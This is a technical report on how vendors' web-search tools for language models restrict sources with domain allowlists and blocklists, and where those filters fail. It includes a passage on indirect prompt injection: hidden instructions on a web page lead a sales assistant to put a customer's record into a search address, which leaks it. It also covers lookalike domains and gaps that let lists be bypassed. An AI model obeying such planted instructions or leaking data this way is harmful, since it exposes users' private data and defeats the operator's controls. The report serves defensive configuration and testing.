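# Domain Allowlists and Source Restrictions for Language Models That Search the Web

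## From fixed document collections to open web search

A language model with a web search tool can look things up before it answers. Companies that sell these tools let the operator, the person or organisation that configures the model for others, choose which websites the tool can use. An allowlist names the only sites the tool may use, while a blocklist names the sites it may not use. Most entries are domains, the part of a web address that identifies a site (cdc.gov, for example). Anthropic's *Server tools*, a page of developer documentation current in November 2026, describes the two lists as controls on which domains the company's model, Claude, can reach.

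Many operators want a model that draws on a known body of material, not just a filter on addresses. An older way of connecting models to documents came close to providing this, so it is the natural comparison for restricted web search.

Suppose a clinic wants a medical assistant that relies on five public health sites: PubMed, which indexes biomedical papers; ClinicalTrials.gov, a registry of trials; and the sites of the World Health Organization and two US agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). OpenAI's web search documentation (November 2026) uses this exact allowlist in a code example, with a question about using the drug semaglutide to treat diabetes. Microsoft sells a similar product, a healthcare agent service that combines an organisation's own documents with built-in sources, including the FDA and CDC. The clinic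 could copy pages from the five sites into its own collection, or it could let the model search the live web and restrict the search to those sites.

### Answering from a fixed collection

Copying the pages gives retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: answering with the help of passages fetched from a document collection. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 and cut every article into 100-word passages, about 21 million in all. One neural network, the encoder, turned each passage $z$ into a list of numbers $d(z)$, and a second one did the same for the user's question $x$, giving $q(x)$. The retriever then scored every passage against the question:

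$$p(z|x) \propto \exp\left(d(z)^\top q(x)\right)$$

The closer the match between the two lists of numbers, the higher the passage ranked. The top five or ten passages went to the generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, which took in the question and a passage together and produced the answer $y$. In the simpler of the two versions, the probability of an answer was a weighted sum over the top $k$ passages:

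$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage. The second is the probability that the generator, with trained weights $\theta$, assigns to the answer given that passage.

A clinic would do the same with pages from its five sites, and Lewis and colleagues suggested giving such a system a medical index (an index is the stored collection that a search ranks). The clinic then holds every document the retriever can return, so staff can list the documents, open any of them, and delete a withdrawn guideline. They can also replace the whole collection without retraining the model. When the researchers replaced a 2016 version of Wikipedia with the 2018 version, the model's answers about who held which office changed accordingly.

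A fixed collection limits the passages a model can retrieve, but not the knowledge stored in its parameters, or weights, $\theta$. This parametric knowledge lets a trained model state a good deal without looking anything up, and it contributes to every answer. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues got 11.8% right among the cases where no retrieved passage contained the correct answer. A system that could only copy answers from passages would have scored zero, though some of the correct answers may have come from clues in the passages and not from memory alone. The researchers found clearer evidence of memory when they gave the generator the opening words "The Sun" with no documents and it completed the Hemingway title *The Sun Also Rises*.

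Even in 2020, researchers knew which documents a system could retrieve, but they knew less about what the model itself had learned in training.

### The search agent's loop

Early RAG systems typically retrieved once per question. According to *ITER* (2026), later systems such as WebGPT and ReAct let the model search repeatedly, reading the results before searching again. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes traditional pipelines, which fix retrieval in advance, from agentic ones, in which the model determines when to retrieve, what to look for and how.

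On the web, this takes two kinds of steps. In the search step, the model sends a query to an index and receives a ranked list of addresses with short extracts. In the fetch step, it opens one address and reads the page. Vendors use different names for these steps. OpenAI lists "search" and "open_page" as actions of a single tool, along with a third for finding text within a page. Anthropic offers web search and web fetch as separate tools. Its *Web fetch tool* (documentation of June 2026) describes the usual combination, in which the model searches for relevant articles, selects the most promising results, fetches their full text, and answers with citations.

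If someone asks the clinic's assistant the semaglutide question, the model might first search for the drug's use in type 2 diabetes and open an FDA label from the results. The label warns about thyroid tumours, so the model then searches for semaglutide and thyroid cancer. The new results include a trial record that it would not otherwise have seen.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write this down formally. At each turn $t$ the agent produces some reasoning $\tau_t$ and an action $a_t$, then receives an observation $o_t$, such as a list of results or the text of a page. The reasoning and the action depend on the whole history so far:

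$$(\tau_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{H}_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's policy, meaning its probabilities for what to do next, and $\mathcal{H}_{t-1}$ contains the question and every earlier turn, including the text of every page already opened. What the agent reads next therefore depends on what it has already read. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* describes this informally, saying that the system searches and reads, "pivoting as needed in reaction to information it encounters".

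The loops can be long. Anthropic's *Web search tool* (November 2026) gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research. Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, the agent that Wang and colleagues studied most closely, averaged about 6 to 16 turns per medical question, depending on the test. OpenAI's *Deep research* (documentation of June 2026) advertises models that work through hundreds of sources for one report.

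Nobody can write such a reading list in advance, and repeating the question does not reproduce it. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent one cybersecurity prompt to Google's deep research agent ten times. The median report cited 79 different addresses. For each pair of reports, the researchers divided the number of addresses that both cited by the number that either cited. The median was just over 0.01, or about two shared addresses for two reports of typical length. The reports agreed more on which companies, products and hacking groups to mention, with a median of 0.12 on the same measure.

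This result comes from one system and one prompt, in a field where new pages appear constantly. The measure also counts two addresses for the same article as different. A medical question confined to five sites would presumably give more overlap. Still, some of the instability comes from outside the agent. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training research agents, reports a test in which 100 queries were sent to Google twice. The results differed noticeably even when the two calls were almost simultaneous, and differed more when they were a week apart.

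With a search agent, the clinic can get a list of the documents consulted only after the answer. OpenAI lets developers request every address the model consulted, which is often more than the answer cites. The clinic can inventory a fixed collection before anyone asks a question, but before a web search it has only the allowlist, a rule about which addresses are acceptable. The allowlist's five entries are sites rather than individual documents, and PubMed alone covers tens of millions of papers and adds more every day.

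### Why operators restrict sources

The obvious reason to restrict sources is reliability. A clinic, for example, does not want an answer to a patient to draw on a forum post about doses. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its healthcare agent service tells customers who use websites as sources to choose ones with relevant and credible content and leave out any that could contain wrong or harmful information.

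The same document warns about planted text. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions where a model will read them, for instance in a web page, in type that human visitors cannot see. The model receives the page and its operator's instructions as text in the same context, and may follow the wrong ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes web pages as an untrusted input. Google searched for real cases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, though the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is a relative increase, so it doesn't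 show how often an agent would meet such a page, and the archive leaves out most social media. An allowlist still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to get the planted text onto one of five sites.

Planted text becomes more dangerous when the model also has access to private data. A web address can contain data, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out. An agent that requests an address containing a patient's name therefore gives that name to whoever runs the site. OpenAI gives the example of a sales assistant that can read customer records and search the web. An attacker's page ranks well for a likely query and contains an invisible instruction to add the current customer's record to the next search. If the model complies, the record leaves the company. Anthropic recommends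 that operators worried about this switch off fetching, cap the number of fetches, or restrict fetching to domains known to be safe.

Operators also have to consider permission. Microsoft says customers should make sure they are allowed to use websites they do not manage. An operator that has agreements with certain publishers can build an allowlist from those agreements.

People who test search agents have their own reason to restrict sources, because the answers to the tests are online. Wang and colleagues study search-time contamination, in which an agent finds a test's own questions or answers on the web while taking the test. Medical exam questions are particularly exposed because revision sites and forums copy them freely. An agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older sets. Testers can block the sites that carry this material,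 or they can still use a fixed document collection instead of the open web. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) explains that BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the web-browsing test BrowseComp, runs on a fixed set of documents so that researchers can compare agents under controlled conditions.

### What an allowlist would have to achieve

All of these operators reach for the same setting, but they need different things from it. It helps to separate three questions.

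In this report, containment is the degree to which a model retrieves material only from sites on the allowlist. Protection against data leakage depends on it most directly, since a single request to an outside server can reveal a patient's details. Containment has to hold during both search and fetching, including when a permitted address redirects the request to a different one.

A search tool that only reaches permitted sites can still return text that the sites' owners did not write. PubMed is a harmless example. Its abstracts come from thousands of journals, so a clinic that trusts PubMed is in effect trusting all of them. Reliability and licensing both depend on who wrote the text, and an attacker who can post on a permitted site has no need to get around the filter.

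A model that can search the web may still answer from its parametric knowledge rather than from what it retrieves. Anthropic states that Claude answers without searching when a request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts or the fundamentals of science, and much of medicine fits that description. When a model does search, the results may add little. Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with and without web search. It scored 89.0% without search and 91.3% with it. Search helped much more on MedXpertQA, a harder set, raising the score from 28.5% to 40.6%.

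## The site filters that search tools offer and how they match addresses

OpenAI's web search tool for developers at first had no site filter. In *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, a thread on the company's forum, a developer asked how to limit laptop bag suggestions to two shops, and a reply said that no setting could do this. One user had added `site:` and a domain to the prompt, as in an ordinary search engine, and it seemed to work. But the model may not follow the prompt, so an operator who needs a strict limit wants the search tool to enforce it.

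Most vendors now offer such a rule, but their filters, as documented in late 2026, differ more than one might expect for such a simple idea.

### What each vendor offers

OpenAI accepts up to 100 allowed domains or up to 100 blocked ones, but its code example sends both lists in one request, allowing the clinic's five health sites and blocking Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That blocklist is redundant if the allowlist works, since none of the blocked sites is part of an allowed one. Sending both lists makes sense when an operator wants most of a site, such as everything under nih.gov except one subdomain (a named part of a site, as docs.example.com is part of example.com). The blocklist must then override the allowlist, but OpenAI does not document which list takes precedence.

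Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud with nearly the same filter. It accepts up to 100 allowed entries and a blocklist with no stated maximum, and Microsoft's example includes both lists. In the company's Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building agents, an operator instead saves the lists in advance in Bing Custom Search and attaches the saved configuration to an agent. According to Microsoft's *Grounding agents with Bing Search tools*, an entry can be a domain, a domain with a path, or a single page. An allowed entry that should include the pages beneath it can have at most two levels of subpages.

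Anthropic's search tool accepts either an allowlist or a blocklist, and a request with both fails with an error. Anthropic publishes no maximum list length, but it has an error code for search requests that are too large and gives a long domain list as the typical cause.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sets the tightest limit. xAI's *Web Search* allows five permitted domains or five excluded ones, never both. The clinic's list would just fit.

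Two companies on the list, Perplexity and Exa, sell search itself to developers. TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, which documents a library that connects to Perplexity's service, gives a limit of 20 entries, which must be all allowed or all blocked. A minus sign in front of an entry blocks it. Entries can be hosts, hosts with paths, or top-level domains, so a single entry could admit everything under .gov. Exa advertises that a request can combine an allowlist and a blocklist, and gives the example of searching 50 trusted sites while ignoring 5 known spam sites. As in OpenAI's example, the blocklist has no effect unless the spam sites fall within the trusted ones.

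Google's filters vary by product. The reference for its programming library lists a blocklist of up to 2,000 domains, which the Gemini API (the direct route to Google's models) does not support, and a date range, which the Vertex AI cloud platform does not support. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* shows only a setting for excluding domains. CX Agent Studio, a product for building conversational agents, does have an allowlist. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* calls the entries "preferred domains" but describes them as domains to restrict results to. It also says that an excluded domain stays out even if it appears in another list.

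In the table below, a dash marks a point that the cited documentation does not specify.

| Service | Allowlist | Blocklist | Both at once | Subdomains | Paths | Date filter | Organisation-wide control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | 100 | 100 | Yes, in its example | Included | – | – | – |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI | 100 | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes, in its example | Included | – | – | Administrators can manage access |
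| Microsoft, Bing Custom Search | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Saved configurations; administrators can disable the tool |
| Anthropic web search | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes, maximum not stated | No | Included | Yes | – | Organisation settings |
| Anthropic web fetch | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes, maximum not stated | No | Included | No | – | Organisation settings |
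| xAI | 5 | 5 | No | – | – | – | – |
| Perplexity, from TanStack | 20 | 20 | No | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Google, Gemini API | No | No | No | – | – | Yes | – |
| Google Cloud, search grounding | – | 2,000 | – | – | – | No | – |
| Google Cloud, CX Agent Studio | 20 | 2,000 | Yes, blocklist wins | – | – | – | – |
| Exa | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes, maximum not stated | Yes | – | – | – | – |

Date filters differ in which date they use. Bing's filter for the last week returns pages that Bing discovered in the last seven days, so it would presumably include an old guideline that Bing had only just found.

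### How a tool compares an address with an entry

Vendors describe the results of matching but don't publish the code that does it. Anthropic gives the most detail, and the following procedure reproduces its documented results. The example uses the address `https://docs.example.com/guide/start?lang=en` and the filter entry `example.com`.

1. Parse the address into its pieces. Here `https` is the scheme, `docs.example.com` is the host, `/guide/start` is the path, and the text after the question mark is the query.
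2. Isolate the host and put it in lower case. The scheme and the query play no further role.
3. Compare the host with the entry from the right, one dot-separated part at a time. Both begin with `com`, then `example`. The entry has now run out, so the host matches, whatever stands further to the left.
4. If the entry also has a path, and if the tool supports paths, compare that with the beginning of the address's path.

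The third step does most of the work. Number the parts of the host from the right as $h_1, \ldots, h_m$ and the parts of the entry as $e_1, \ldots, e_n$. The host matches when

$$n \le m \quad \text{and} \quad h_i = e_i \ \text{ for every } i = 1, \ldots, n$$

The comparison starts at the right because whoever registers a domain can create any name by adding to the left of it. The owner of attacker.net can therefore create `example.com.attacker.net`, which a hasty reader might mistake for a page on example.com.

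The next table applies the procedure to nine addresses, leaving out `https://` for readability. The last column follows Anthropic's rules for web search.

| Address | Entry `example.com` | Entry `docs.example.com` | Entry `example.com/blog` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `example.com/about` | Match | No | No |
| `v2.docs.example.com/guide` | Match | Match | No |
| `blog.example.com/post-1` | Match | No | No |
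| `example.com/blog/post-1` | Match | No | Match |
| `docs.example.com/blog/post-1` | Match | Match | Unclear |
| `example.com/blogging-tips` | Match | No | Unclear |
| `notexample.com/blog` | No | No | No |
| `example.com.attacker.net/blog` | No | No | No |
| `attacker.net/?to=example.com/blog` | No | No | No |

A tool that looked for the text "example.com" anywhere in the address would get the last three rows wrong. Checking only whether the host ends in that text would still let `notexample.com` through, so the tool has to compare the host part by part.

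The two cells are unclear because Anthropic's documentation has gaps. Anthropic includes subdomains automatically, but doesn't specify whether this still holds when an entry has a path. It also states that a path entry matches anything after the path, but not whether an entry ending in `/blog` matches `/blogging-tips`. A plain text comparison would match, because `/blogging-tips` begins with `/blog`, but a comparison of whole path segments would not. Operators can test this if the difference matters to them.

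Support for wildcards, the asterisks that stand for any text, also varies. Anthropic accepts them in the path, as in `example.com/*/articles`, but rejects `*.example.com`, which would be unnecessary because `example.com` already covers its subdomains. *Web Search*, the documentation from OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many vendors' models, describes an older search plugin that accepts `*.substack.com`. A list that uses this form would fail at Anthropic.

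### What the rule does to the clinic's list

The examples from OpenAI and Microsoft both list `www.fda.gov`, but the FDA keeps its database of drug labels at `www.accessdata.fda.gov`. The two hosts are separate subdomains of `fda.gov`. Under Anthropic's rule, an entry for `docs.example.com` doesn't cover `api.example.com`, so an entry for `www.fda.gov` on the clinic's list wouldn't cover the semaglutide label.

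Similarly, the entry `pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov` covers PubMed's abstracts but not PubMed Central, the archive of full papers hosted at `pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov`. An assistant with this allowlist could read in an abstract that a trial found a side effect but couldn't open the paper's methods section.

OpenAI and Microsoft may treat a leading `www` specially. Neither company documents this, although Microsoft's formatting advice replaces `https://www.microsoft.com/` with `microsoft.com`. It is safer to write `fda.gov`, which includes the labels and everything else on the agency's subdomains. On xAI's tool, the clinic has no spare entries for the missing hosts, so it can add them without dropping a site only by widening an existing entry.

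A blocklist entry that is too narrow lets unwanted material through. Microsoft's example blocks `en.wikipedia.org` and `www.reddit.com`. Under the right-to-left rule, this leaves open the German Wikipedia and `old.reddit.com`, which shows the same posts in Reddit's earlier design. OpenAI's version of the example blocks `wikipedia.org` and `reddit.com`, which closes both gaps. Glitch9's *Class XWebSearch*, the reference for a third-party library, also calls for entries without subdomains in xAI's blocklist.

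### Entries with paths in search and fetch

An operator who trusts only part of a site may want to list `example.com/blog`. With Anthropic's tools, this works for web search but not for web fetch. Anthropic states that web fetch compares only the domain and that an entry with a path never matches any address. The tool doesn't shorten the entry to `example.com`.

Although Anthropic does not spell this out, it follows that an allowlist made up entirely of path entries permits no fetches. If an operator puts only `example.com/blog` on the allowlist of both tools, the search tool returns posts from the blog. When the model tries to open one, the fetch tool blocks the request because no address matches the only entry on its list.

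On a blocklist, the same entry does not block fetches. If an operator blocked `example.com/forum` to keep patients' posts about doses out of the clinic's answers, the forum would disappear from search results. The fetch tool could still open the forum if the model found a link to it on another page.

The allowlist mistake is easy to notice because fetches fail, and Anthropic's error codes include one for addresses that the domain rules block. The blocklist mistake produces no error because the fetch succeeds as usual. Anthropic's fetch filter cannot block only a site's forum unless the forum has its own subdomain. Without one, the operator has to block all of `example.com`, or keep it off an allowlist, to stop the model from fetching forum pages.

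Operators could also have learned the wrong rule from Anthropic. A version of its web fetch page from early 2026, when Claude 4.6 was current, listed subpaths such as `example.com/blog` as supported. Filters based on that page are worth checking against the current rule.

### Lookalike domain names

Two different domain names can look the same on screen. Anthropic's example is аmazon.com, whose first letter is a Cyrillic "а". Security researchers call this a homograph attack.

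The domain name system works with unaccented Latin letters, digits and hyphens, so software converts other scripts into a coded form. The Cyrillic name becomes `xn--mazon-3ve.com`. A filter that compares the coded forms finds only `com` in common with the real shop's address.

If `amazon.com` is on an allowlist, the fake therefore doesn't match and the tool refuses it. The greater risk is that someone writing the allowlist can copy the fake domain into it from a malicious email, and a colleague reviewing the entries will see nothing odd. A blocklist containing `amazon.com` lets the fake through, but an attacker can get past a blocklist with any unlisted name. The lookalike's added advantage is that a human reader will trust it in a citation.

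Anthropic also warns that programs may parse Unicode, the standard that covers the world's scripts, differently in web addresses. If the filter converts a character and the program that opens the page doesn't, the filter could check one site while the program opens another. Anthropic advises using names in plain ASCII, the basic English character set, where possible, testing filters with lookalike variants, and auditing the lists regularly. A short script can flag entries with non-ASCII characters, but it won't catch `examp1e.com`, where the digit 1 replaces the letter l.

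### Who controls the list

In most of these examples, a programmer writes the list into the request and the model cannot change it. In the Perplexity tool that TanStack describes, the site filter is an input field alongside the query, so the model can set it for each search. This is useful when an agent needs to search one newspaper's archive and then return to the wider web, but it is a weak restriction because the model can leave the field empty.

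Unique's platform lets administrators configure search engines for an AI assistant. The administrator can set a value for a setting such as a site filter and decide whether to expose the setting to the assistant. If the setting is exposed, the value is a default that the assistant can override; otherwise, every search uses the administrator's value. The clinic would want to leave its site filter unexposed.

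Large organisations may also want one list to apply across many teams. Anthropic's documentation refers to organisation-level settings for web search and fetch, in addition to the lists in each request. Anthropic's desktop app has a separate list of permitted network hosts, which applies to web fetch and shell commands but not to web search, so an administrator who fills in only that list has not restricted what the model can find by searching.

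### Filters that get lost on the way

An allowlist restricts a search only if the search tool applies it. OpenAI supports filters only in the `web_search` tool of its Responses API, the newer interface to its models. The older `web_search_preview` tool still runs but does not support filters. The search models in Chat Completions, the earlier interface, do not support them either. OpenAI states that the preview tool ignores the setting that turns off live web access, but does not say whether the tool rejects a filter or ignores it.

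Old tool names still appear in other companies' documentation. Cloudflare's *Web Search* covers a gateway to several vendors' models and lists Anthropic's settings for allowed and blocked domains. According to a preview build of the same page, the gateway accepts both the current and preview names for OpenAI's search tool, but Cloudflare's examples use the preview tool. A developer who copied an example and added an allowlist would be sending the list to a tool that doesn't support it.

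Anthropic's basic search tool, dated March 2025, accepts the same domain lists as its newer versions. Claude deployments hosted on Azure support only the basic version, but that limitation alone should not prevent them from filtering by domain.

A setting that the service supports can be missing from the software development kit (SDK), the vendor's library for calling the service. OpenAI's TypeScript example includes a comment that the published SDK omits the blocklist, so the code has to suppress the resulting type error. Microsoft describes workarounds for the .NET and Java libraries. The service accepts the field in each case, but a programmer who relies on the editor's suggestions may conclude that no blocklist exists.

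The riskiest cases involve software that connects an operator to several vendors. chatlas, a Python library from Posit, offers one web search function for models from different companies. It passes allowlists to OpenAI and Claude, and blocklists to Claude and Google. Posit states that providers silently ignore parameters they don't support. If the clinic tested its assistant with Claude and then switched to a Google model without changing anything else, the allowlist would stop working and the assistant would search the open web with no error message.

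LiteLLM, another library and gateway, documents its domain filter inconsistently. Its general search page lists the filter among parameters that work across all providers, but its *Grounding with Bing Search (Microsoft Foundry)* marks the filter as ignored, with "no equivalent", in both of its modes. Microsoft provides domain lists for web search in Foundry through a saved Bing configuration, so the limit seems to come from how LiteLLM connects to the service.

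LiteLLM can also replace a model's own search with one from another provider. According to LiteLLM's *Web Search Integration*, most of those providers receive only the query string from the model's call, so an allowlist set on the original search tool probably doesn't reach the provider that runs the search unless the operator sets it again in the gateway.

OpenRouter handles the same problem more openly. If a developer sets a site filter for a Google model, OpenRouter switches by default to Exa's search engine, which can apply the filter. If the developer has specified Google's own search, the request fails with an error. Switching to Exa keeps the filter but changes the search index, so the clinic might get different pages from the same five sites. OpenRouter's SDK also converts OpenAI-style search tools, including preview versions, into OpenRouter's own. OpenRouter supports allowlists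 with most search engines but not with Perplexity, even though Perplexity's own service has a site filter.

Secondary documentation also goes out of date, though a wrong limit is much less serious than losing the filter altogether. The tidyverse page for ellmer, an R library, gives OpenAI's maximum as 20 domains, but OpenAI now documents 100.

Operators can check for a lost filter by allowing one site, asking about something it doesn't cover, and looking at the full list of addresses the tool returns. Results from a dozen other sites would suggest that the filter never arrived. An empty list is harder to interpret. Anthropic returns an empty list, with no error, whenever a search finds nothing, so a misspelled entry could look much like a working filter. Asking a question that the permitted site does answer would distinguish the two. A stray result can have causes other than a lost filter.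 In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reports blocked domains among the results of a direct request to OpenAI.

### Curated indexes

A vendor can also build a smaller index and sell access to it, so the operator doesn't have to filter a general one. Google Cloud's *Web Grounding for Enterprise* describes an index that holds a subset of what Google Search covers and is aimed at customers in healthcare, finance and the public sector. Google updates fast-changing content every 6 hours and the whole index every 24 hours.

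The product is mainly for organisations that cannot let a search provider log their data, though it sounds close to what the clinic wants. Google recommends ordinary search grounding to everyone else because its index is broader and fresher. Google selects pages for the product's index automatically, based on the expected needs of each sector, so a page's inclusion doesn't mean that a medical editor approved it. The clinic can exclude sites, since Google Cloud's code reference for the product includes a blocklist of up to 2,000 domains, but the reference includes no equivalent allowlist for the five sites the clinic trusts.

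Google's Developer Knowledge API searches a much narrower index, covering public developer documentation from Google's own sites, such as the guides for Firebase and the Go programming language. Google publishes the list of included sites, so developers can see before they query which sites an answer might draw on, though the pages still change. They can also limit a query to one or more of these sites by name.

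Operators can also build their own index. Tian_Zhh asked on Google's forum how to restrict Gemini's search to certain domains (*How to enable domain filtering in Gemini search grounding?*). A reply explained that the standard feature had no such filter and recommended Vertex AI Search, which can index chosen sites. vishalanand.ai wanted Gemini to cover every public page of a domain and got much the same advice (*How to Restrict Gemini Grounding Search to Specific Domain(s)?*). For the clinic, this would be nearly the same as going back to copying the pages into its own collection.

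Bing Custom Search offers less control than that, because it searches only public pages that Bing has already indexed. Microsoft warns that Bing can take several days to pick up new or updated content. If one of the clinic's five sites withdrew a guideline in the morning, the assistant might still find it that afternoon.

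## Where the filter acts during a search and how often other sites appear

A search tool can apply an allowlist inside the index, before it ranks any pages, or it can rank the whole web and then delete the results from other sites. An operator can also write the list into the model's instructions and rely on the model to follow it. The clinic's five entries can produce quite different results depending on the method.

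### Filtering before or after ranking

Suppose a patient asks the clinic's assistant whether semaglutide causes hair loss. If the search engine filters before it ranks, it removes every page outside the five sites, ranks the rest and returns the top 20. A PubMed abstract that would have ranked 400th in an unrestricted search might rank first. The list will usually contain all 20 results, but the lower ones may be poor matches because the engine has fewer pages to choose from.

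An engine that filters afterwards ranks everything, takes the top 20 and deletes the results from other sites. The abstract in 400th place never had a chance. If a share $p$ of the ranked results comes from permitted sites and the engine takes the top $k$, then $kp$ results survive on average. With 3% of results on permitted sites, that is $20 \times 0.03 = 0.6$. If each result has the same independent chance of coming from a permitted site, the probability that none survives is

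$$(1-p)^k = 0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

So more than half of the searches would return nothing, and another third would return a single page.

| Share of ranked results on permitted sites | Average number left in the top 20 | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 3% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 10% | 2 | 12% |
| 30% | 6 | Under 0.1% |

In practice, results from allowed sites cluster by question. A question about a drug label may bring up a page of FDA results, while a question about a local pharmacy brings up none. For the same average share, this clustering makes empty lists more common than the table shows.

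The engine can compensate by ranking more pages before it filters. If 3% of results are from permitted sites, it would need the top 99 results for a 95% chance of finding at least one permitted page, and about 333 to find ten on average.

Late filtering matters much less for a blocklist. If the blocked sites account for 3% of results, deleting them leaves an average of 19.4 of the top 20.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents where its filter acts. Anthropic links an error code to long domain lists, which weakly suggests that the search service receives the list with the query. The service could then filter inside the index, but it could just as well apply the list after ranking.

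### Leaving the choice to the model

A model can follow an instruction to restrict its sources by writing a narrower query or by disregarding unwanted results after reading them. In *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, the thread about laptop bags, one reply recommended prompting as a way to filter the final output, especially to block certain domains. By that point the model has already read the blocked pages. A dose from a patient forum could still influence the clinic's answer even if the answer doesn't cite the forum, and the model would also have read any instructions planted on the page.

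The model may also fail to follow the instruction. In *Limiting Gemini 2.0 Pro grounding searches to a specific domain?*, a user prompted Google's model to put `site:` and a domain in its queries and reported that it didn't seem to work. In *"Latest" Web Search Tool Ignoring System Prompt Entirely*, a developer using GPT-4.1 reported that the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, had no effect after they switched to OpenAI's newer search tool. A reply confirmed the bug for the company's GPT-4 models, and a later post announced a fix. Until then, an allowlist in the system prompt would have had no effect, although the tool had a dedicated setting for permitted sites.

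Models now also choose sites without being asked. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, reports figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks how chatbots respond to a set of prompts. For those prompts, the share of ChatGPT's search queries containing `site:` hovered between 0.3% and 0.5% for weeks, then jumped to 16–17% on August 8, 2026. Willison suspects that the model fills in a separate field for domains rather than typing `site:` itself. Either way, the model decides afresh for each search, so the system's operator can't rely on it to restrict sources. If the model narrows a search to a site outside the allowlist, an enforced filter should return no results.

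### Permitted sites that refuse the crawler

An allowlist can't add pages to a search index. Search companies build their indexes with crawlers, programs that automatically visit sites and collect their pages. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away.

If a site opts out of OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, its pages do not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though the site can still appear as a navigational link. A change to robots.txt takes about 24 hours to take effect. OpenAI describes this rule for ChatGPT and doesn't mention the search tool it sells to developers, which presumably works the same way.

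Perplexity does not index the text of a page that its crawler is not allowed to read, but it may still index the domain, the headline and a brief factual summary. A search restricted to that site could therefore return a result that contains no text from the page except its headline. Anthropic also says that its crawlers follow robots.txt. Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* quotes Anthropic's warning to site owners that blocking its search crawler may reduce their visibility in results.

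If the World Health Organization blocked a vendor's crawler, the clinic's searches would draw on only four of the five sites on its allowlist, and the clinic would get no error message. The clinic could also lose part of a site, because owners set crawler rules separately for each subdomain.

A model may still be able to fetch a page that doesn't appear in search. OpenAI uses a separate program, ChatGPT-User, to visit pages in response to a user's question, and says that robots.txt may not apply to those visits. Anthropic lets site owners refuse such visits as well.

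Some search tools don't visit the live site. Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, answers searches and fetches from Amazon's own index and cache, a stored snapshot of web pages. Amazon's mid-2026 documentation describes a setting for external web access, but turning it on does not yet make the tool visit live pages. If the cache lacks a page, the model may tell the user or answer from other information it has. OpenAI's tool has a similar mode that uses only stored pages, but it is off by default.

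A refused crawler and late filtering can both leave the clinic with short or empty lists. To tell them apart, the clinic can allow a single site and search for the exact title of one of its pages. Even an engine that filters afterwards should rank that page near the top, so if it doesn't appear, the index probably doesn't contain it. A refused crawler is only one possible reason for that. In November 2026, someone reported in the title of a thread on OpenAI's forum that a publicly accessible site returned no results.

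### The report of 13 leaks in 213 test cases

The filter can also fail in the opposite way, by letting through a result from a site it should have blocked. The most detailed public report of this is the forum thread *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, last active on September 21, 2026.

The developer used OpenAI's Responses API with the model gpt-5.4-mini and required it to search. The example request blocks two domains, shown as placeholders in place of the real names, and asks for basic information about a company identified by its website address. Blocked domains appeared among the listed sources in 13 of 213 test cases. The developer had ruled out the obvious mistakes. The request used the current search tool, not the preview version, and the blocklist had fewer than 100 entries, none of which included `https://` or a path.

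One person replied that other sites might appear because OpenAI's servers enforce the list inconsistently, because the tool treats two forms of a host name as different sites, or because the filter acts only after retrieval. They suggested sending the request without the software library, testing subdomains and redirects, and checking whether the other sites influenced the answers or only appeared in the source list. The thread contains no results from these tests.

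The developer then reported that the number of leaks changed from run to run: "Sometimes it is 5, sometimes 13, and sometimes 65." The developer was no longer sure what the source list contained. Another participant could not reproduce the problem but confirmed that the Python library's type definitions, like the TypeScript ones, omit the blocklist. In the last message, the developer said they had not seen the leak again but had run the workflow only two or three more times.

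Taken at face value, 13 out of 213 is a rate of 6.1%. The Wilson method, a standard way to put a margin of error around a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 3.6% to 10.2%. An agent often searches several times for one answer, so even a low rate can add up. If each of ten requests leaks independently with probability 0.061, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1 - (1 - 0.061)^{10} \approx 0.47$$

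At the two ends of the interval, the chance would be 31% and 66%.

The developer's later counts make these numbers hard to trust. The interval assumes that every request has the same chance of a leak. The developer doesn't specify how many cases the other runs had, but if they also had 213, 5 leaks would be 2.3% and 65 would be 31%. A constant rate of 6.1% would almost never produce 65 leaks. Something must have differed between runs, such as the search index, OpenAI's software or the test cases, so a single rate would not describe them all.

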